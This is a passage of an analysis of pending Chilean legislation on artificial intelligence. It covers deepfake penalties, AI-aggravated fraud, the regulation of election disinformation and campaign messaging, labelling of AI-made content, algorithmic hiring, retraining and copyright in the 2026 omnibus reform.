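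### Prison, or a fine and removal?

The deepfake bill relies on large fines and a 72-hour removal duty instead of prison. Oddly, its fines for fake sexual videos would be much higher than the digital violence bill's fines for real ones. The digital violence bill would fine someone who publishes a real sexual video of a former girlfriend at most 20 UTM, although he could also go to prison. The deepfake bill would fine someone who publishes a fake one at least 100 UTM under its original text, and at least 5,000 UTM under the version that reached the Chamber's floor in July. If both bills pass in their present forms, Congress will have to explain the difference and decide whether a person can receive both penalties for one video.

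For victims, removing the images is often more urgent than either penalty, and a criminal trial is a slow way to do it. Jabbaz Rosenbaum reports that many Chilean victims use American copyright law instead, because global platforms respond faster to a copyright notice than to a Chilean court order. Copyright notices were not meant to protect privacy, so they should work best for a woman whose selfie was used to make the fake, and less well if someone else took the photograph and owns the rights.

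Fines are possible without a special deepfake law. In two cases of AI-made nudes of teenagers, Spain's data protection agency fined people for processing personal data unlawfully. Critics thought the fines were too low to deter anyone.

Jabbaz Rosenbaum's own proposal is about compensation. She would keep the ordinary fault rule for low-risk deepfakes, presume fault for high-risk ones, and make liability strict for intimate fakes made without consent, so that the victim would not have to prove negligence or intent. Strict liability would make little difference in a suit against the person who made the picture, since making it is clearly a fault already, but it could matter a great deal in a claim against the company behind an undressing app, which would otherwise blame its customer.

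The sensible combination is a modest criminal offence for those who publish and a quick removal procedure that doesn't depend on a conviction. A bill that only defines a crime doesn't need a Supreme Court opinion, but adding a new court procedure for removal could require one.

### Does fraud with AI need its own rule?

Nine deputies introduced boletín 15.935-07 on 15 May 2023. According to Facultad de Medicina UC's *Ficha Legislativa* (2023), they were Eric Aedo, a Christian Democrat; Daniel Lilayu of the right-wing UDI; Karen Medina, Rubén Darío Oyarzo and Gaspar Rivas of the populist Partido de la Gente; and the independents Tomás Lagomarsino, Erika Olivera, Francisco Pulgar and Joanna Pérez. Six of them, including Aedo as chair, sat on the 13-member science committee that received the bill, but the committee had not put it on its agenda by 28 June 2023. The Chamber's constitution committee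 was due to examine the bill after the science committee.

The bill has one article with three changes to the Criminal Code. The first would add "artificial intelligence" and "similar technologies" to Article 468, which punishes people who defraud others by using a false name, pretending to have influence or property, or using "any other similar deception". If a caller uses AI to clone a young man's voice and persuades his grandmother to transfer two million pesos, the offence is the same as it would be without AI. The caller has deceived her by using a false name, which Article 468 already punishes.

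The drafting is also faulty. The new words come at the end of a list of things that a fraudster pretends to have, such as goods, credit or businesses. Read literally, the amendment would punish someone who pretends to have AI, so it fits a start-up selling a fake AI product better than a fraudster who uses AI to clone a voice.

The changes to Article 469 would have more effect. That article imposes the maximum of the ordinary fraud penalties on certain offenders, such as jewellers who cheat on the quality of gold or traders who use false weights. A new number 7 would add anyone who commits fraud "using means such as artificial intelligence". The person who called the grandmother would then fall under both articles, and the prosecutor could ask for the higher penalty. The argument for this is that AI lets one person deceive thousands of victims cheaply, but then the number of victims or the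 total loss would be a better reason for a longer sentence than the use of AI.

A new number 8 would punish people who make, program or use AI to defraud someone. It does not require a victim to lose anything, so it could extend the law to someone who builds a voice-cloning tool for scammers but never makes a call. But the penalties for fraud depend on the size of the loss, and the bill includes no way to set a penalty when there is no loss.

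Fraud traditionally requires deceiving a person, so it may not cover using a cloned voice to get past a bank's automatic voice check. Congress had already dealt with much of this problem in the 2022 law on computer crime, which punishes manipulating a computer system for gain at someone else's expense.

The bill's background material raises the possibility that AI systems could be criminally liable, but none of the bill's three changes would make an AI system liable for anything. The material also wrongly cites a 2017 European Parliament resolution as having created the category of "electronic person". The resolution only asked the European Commission to consider such a status, and it concerned civil law.

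A few weeks later, five senators proposed a broader bill, *Boletín N° 16.021-07*, which would make the use of AI an aggravating circumstance for any crime (Pugh, Ebensperger and colleagues, 2023). Congress would not have to amend each offence, but the bill would treat important and trivial uses alike. An extortionist who asked a chatbot to correct his spelling could get a longer sentence than one who wrote the same threat unaided. Because ordinary phones and word processors now include AI, the circumstance could apply to a large share of planned crimes unless the senators limited it to cases where AI made the crime more harmful or harder to detect.

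## What do the bills on elections, work and education propose?

Several election bills could apply to AI, though most deal with disinformation or campaign messages of any kind. It is unclear whether any pending motion would specifically regulate AI at work or in schools. *Desafíos regulatorios de la IA en Latam* (Fernández de Córdova, Forero and colleagues, 2025) counted 14 Chilean bills directly linked to AI by mid-September 2025, of which only the framework bill had made substantial progress, so any labour or education bill among the other 13 was still at an early stage.

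A broader motion, boletín 17.112-19, proposed limits on AI development to protect human rights. CNC, Chile's national chamber of commerce, includes the motion in its 2026 list of bills, *Movimientos proyectos semanas del 11 al 15 de mayo*.

### The Pérez bill

On 15 July 2025, Marlene Pérez, deputy leader of the UDI's group in the Chamber, announced a bill against electoral disinformation. That morning Evelyn Matthei, the presidential candidate of Pérez's coalition, had complained of a "disgusting" campaign against her. Semanario Local (2025) reported that, four months before the vote, altered images and AI-made videos of presidential candidates had become common on social media.

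Under the proposal, Chile's electoral service, Servel, could investigate and fine anyone who uses AI or other technology to create or spread false content on social media in order to affect a candidacy. The fine would be 10 to 200 UTM, with the maximum worth almost 14 million pesos at the time. Including other technologies makes sense, because a crudely edited video can mislead a voter as well as a generated one.

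It is unclear whether Pérez filed the bill. Semanario Local reported that she had announced its entry into Congress, but it gave no boletín number. Congress numbers bills in order, so one from that July would have a number slightly below the deepfake bill's 17.795. Either way, it came too late for the presidential election, held on 16 November and 14 December. The Observatorio Complutense de Desinformación, a Spanish research group, studied disinformation around the campaign. The next scheduled nationwide elections are the local ones in October 2028, so Congress has time to improve the text.

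Pérez's bill would first need to address Servel's role, because Article 65 lets only the President give a public body new functions. Pérez could argue that Servel already investigates and fines breaches of campaign rules, so her bill would add a new infringement rather than a new function. But deciding whether a video is false is very different from checking a candidate's accounts, so leaving that decision to the courts would be safer. Changing the main electoral law also requires the votes of more than half of all sitting deputies and senators, a higher threshold than for an ordinary bill.

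Timing is another problem. Pérez pointed out that the presidential campaigns had not formally begun, and candidates had until 18 August to register. If the rule protected only registered candidates, or applied only during the official campaign period, it would not cover the videos that prompted it.

The bill also seems better suited to punishing individuals than organised campaigns. Servel would have to identify who was behind an anonymous account before fining anyone, and the announcement mentioned no duty for platforms to help. The easiest people to fine would be those who shared a fake under their own names, many of whom probably believed it was real.

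### A satirical video of a candidate

Suppose a comedian uses AI to make a realistic video of a candidate promising to move the capital to the town where the candidate has a beach house. The candidate never made this promise. The comedian posts the video two weeks before the vote and would be glad if the joke lost the candidate votes.

Under the wording Pérez announced, the comedian could be fined because the video is false, he made it with AI, and he wanted to affect a candidacy. People who shared it to affect the candidacy could be fined too. The announcement mentioned no exception for satire.

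The comedian could reply that a joke isn't "false content", because it doesn't ask anyone to believe it. This is a reasonable reading, but Servel would have to accept it in the middle of a campaign, probably after a complaint from the candidate's party. Servel also runs the election, so it needs every party's trust, and having to decide which jokes count as false content would put some of that trust at risk.

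The purpose test doesn't help much, since nearly all campaign material aims to affect a candidacy. In April 2023, for example, the US Republican National Committee published a video with AI-made pictures of the disasters it expected if Joe Biden won again. The pictures showed events that had not happened and were obviously meant to affect his candidacy, but most people would still call the video a political argument.

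The deepfake bill has an exception for satire, but the lowest fine in its July 2026 version is 25 times the highest fine in the Pérez proposal. If Congress passed both, the comedian's penalty would depend heavily on which law the authorities applied.

A narrower election rule would work better. It could cover fakes that a reasonable voter would take for real recordings, and require that the person who published them knew they were false. This rule would probably not cover the beach-house video, but it would clearly cover a fake video in which a candidate announces the night before the vote that he is withdrawing. If it also applied to voting procedures, it would cover a fake announcement that polling stations in one district had moved. For fakes like these last two, a quick correction matters more than a fine, because the fine would come after the count.

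### Calls, messages and "fake news"

An earlier motion, *Proyecto que modifica la ley 18.700* (2023), boletín 16.378-06, would ban electoral propaganda by telephone, text message, email or messaging platform unless the recipient has expressly consented. The ban would apply whether or not the message is true. A candidate who broke it would pay 20 to 30 UTM, or about 1.43 to 2.15 million pesos at the September 2026 value.

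The motion grew out of the 2023 campaign for the Constitutional Council, the elected body that drafted a new constitution. Voters received many calls and texts, and deputy Gonzalo Winter asked Servel whether the mass messages were legal. Servel replied in June 2023 that the law did not prohibit them. It said senders had to respect electoral and data protection law, but only the courts could decide who was liable.

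AI appears only in the bill's reasons, which mention scam calls with cloned voices and a fake 2022 video of Ukraine's president asking his people to surrender. The article applies equally to a recording of the candidate, a clone of the candidate's voice and a volunteer reading from a script. One advantage is that a court can check whether someone consented to a call much more easily than whether the message was false. The comedian could still post his video on social media, but a rival candidate could not send it to thousands of strangers on WhatsApp.

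The Chilean motion's weakness is that it would fine only candidates. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant who had worked for a rival candidate was responsible, and the rival's campaign denied knowing about the calls. Under the motion, a consultant acting alone would escape the fine, and to fine the candidate, the authorities would have to prove that the candidate had used the calls. Extending the fine to whoever orders or pays for the messages would close most of this gap.

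Two older Senate motions are broader. Harboe, Rincón and Pugh, in *Boletín N° 13.698-07*, proposed limiting political parties' access to personal information and regulating the spread of "fake news" in politics. These aims are related because personal data helps a campaign choose which voters to mislead. Rincón, Araya and colleagues, in *Boletín N° 15.603-07*, proposed amending several laws to protect people against false content and hate speech on digital platforms. Both bills predate the first general AI bill of April 2023, as their numbers show. Neither has AI in its title, and both face the difficulty of deciding what is false.

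### Labels on AI-made content

Boletín 17.618-19 would require AI-generated content to carry a visible notice, "Creado por IA" ("Created by AI"), and metadata or watermarks that identify its origin. Judging by its number, the bill probably entered Congress between December 2024 and August 2025. Unlike the Pérez proposal, it would apply all year and to all subjects. It is meant to prevent scams and sexual deepfakes as well as political manipulation.

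Only the visible notice is meant for the viewer, since the other marks are read by software. Metadata is information stored in a file, such as the name of the program that made it. It is easy to lose because a screenshot creates a new file without it. A watermark is a pattern in the picture or sound that people don't notice but a detector can find. It survives copying better than metadata does, but a determined user can often damage it or choose a model that doesn't add one.

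Renzo Gandolfi Díaz, a law academic at Universidad Andrés Bello, supports labelling but thinks this bill could have little practical effect. In an August column in Semanario Local (2025), he asks whether "AI-generated content" includes a portrait that AI has only brightened or brought into focus. If it does, the notice will appear on a large share of ordinary photographs and people will stop reading it. He proposes separate definitions for content that AI creates, helps to create or merely retouches. The European AI Act already makes a similar distinction, exempting tools that help with standard editing, and Chile could copy it.

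He also asks who would enforce the rule, since no state agency can check millions of images a day. He suggests a future national AI agency or the existing Transparency Council, but under Article 65 deputies can't create the agency or give the council new duties. They could instead let victims enforce the rule. For instance, a court could presume that someone who published a realistic fake without a label meant to deceive, unless that person proved otherwise. That presumption would suit a claim for compensation better than a criminal charge.

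Gandolfi would also require developers to watermark content as it is generated. This is probably his most useful suggestion, because it doesn't depend on the honesty of the person who publishes a fake. It would work best with large commercial services, since a fraudster can run a downloadable model on his own computer and turn the watermark off.

For the comedian, labelling is the least burdensome of these rules. A small notice would hardly spoil the joke and would help him show that he didn't intend to deceive anyone. But viewers might come to treat unlabelled videos as real, which would help people who ignore the law.

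### AI at work

Employers in Chile already use algorithms to help choose staff, assign shifts, evaluate performance and monitor working time, often without discussing it with workers and without specific rules. *Experiencias y reflexiones sobre inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, a study by the Dirección del Trabajo, the state's labour inspectorate, describes these practices but can't show how common they are, because it relies mostly on documents from a few cases in the Santiago region in 2025. In one case, a union at a media-monitoring company bargained collectively over AI and the relocation of work.

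A 2022 law on delivery and transport platforms already prohibits algorithms that discriminate between workers, for example when they allocate jobs or calculate pay. The new data protection law gives people a right to object to automated decisions that significantly affect them. There are exceptions, such as decisions needed for a contract, but even then the person can ask for an explanation and a human review. The framework bill would add heavier obligations for AI used in employment if lawmakers keep its high-risk category.

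A motion could do the most good in hiring. *Algorithmic discrimination in automated recruitment and hiring processes*, by Coddou Mc Manus and Padilla Parga, examines problems of substance, evidence and procedure in Chilean law. Evidence is a problem because a rejected applicant doesn't know how a hiring program scored her or anyone else, so she may not even suspect discrimination. A program can also disadvantage women without using their sex, for instance by giving lower scores to people with career gaps.

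The Labour Code prohibits discriminatory job offers but excludes them from the special court procedure that protects workers' fundamental rights. That procedure makes a case easier to prove, because the employer has to justify its conduct once the worker shows enough signs of a violation. Deputies could extend the procedure to job applicants and require employers to disclose the main criteria a hiring program uses. Neither change would need a new agency, though the first would probably need an opinion from the Supreme Court.

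Replacement by AI is harder to deal with in a motion. An employer can already dismiss someone because of the "needs of the business", which include modernisation. The worker normally receives a month's pay for each year of service, up to 11 months. A deputy might want to double this for people who lose their jobs to AI, but under Article 65 only the President can also propose compulsory increases in private-sector workers' economic benefits. She could more safely propose that companies be required to tell workers in advance of plans to automate their tasks.

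The main proposal for performers is the deepfake bill's consent rule. The Labour Code already requires employers to get entertainment workers' express permission before exploiting their image for purposes outside the main job. It refers to image, so it is less clear whether it covers a cloned voice. An actor who needs the work may also accept whatever terms the producer offers. A useful addition would be a rule that consent to a digital double must be given in a separate document that states the use and the fee.

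### Education and retraining

In September 2026, the deputies Stephan Schubert, Erich Grohs and Alejandro Riquelme wrote to ministries asking them to strengthen digital retraining and treat AI as a way to help people find work, according to Cooperativa's *Diputados proponen plan de capacitación en IA ante desempleo* (2026). A letter was an obvious choice because a training programme costs public money, which deputies can't propose spending in a bill, but it creates no obligation to fund or run one. A day later, BioBioChile's *Eventual fast track y medidas ante irrupción de la IA* (2026) presented measures on AI as part of a possible response to the country's employment crisis.

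A Chamber resolution carries more political weight than a letter from three deputies, because a majority votes for it and the government has 30 days to give a reasoned reply. Neither is a law, though, and the government can reply to a resolution by saying it disagrees. News reports about deputies "proposing" an AI plan may therefore describe something that has no boletín number and will never reach the Senate.

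The same limits would apply to any bill on AI in schools. The education ministry prepares the national curriculum and the National Education Council approves it, so a motion could add AI to the general aims in the education law, but those two bodies would still decide the content of lessons. Paying for teacher training would need the President's support. Deputies have more freedom to regulate what happens in class. Congress restricted pupils' use of mobile phones in class in late 2025, and a similar bill could require schools to adopt rules on AI in homework and exams. Such a rule would cost little, though a school with no trained staff might copy another school's policy.

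### Copyright in the omnibus reform

The government has also tried to make AI rules outside the framework bill, using its 2026 omnibus reform, the *megarreforma*, to propose an article on AI and intellectual property. By early July the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, was promising a third version. *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (El Mostrador, 2026) reported serious doubts in the Senate's finance committee about whether the article belonged in the reform. *Inteligencia artificial y derecho de autor* (Azuaje Pirela, 2025) explains the wider dispute over training AI on protected works. Authors want developers to ask permission, credit them and pay, while developers argue that licences would make innovation slower and more expensive. The framework bill once offered developers a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. It also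 included a duty to give rights holders access to information about the data used in training. Both provisions had been removed from the text that went to the Senate on 7 October 2025. It is unclear what the third version of the omnibus article would have allowed or whether it survived. But the substitute amendment of 4 December leaves the use of copyrighted works for Congress to debate, so the omnibus reform probably didn't settle the matter.
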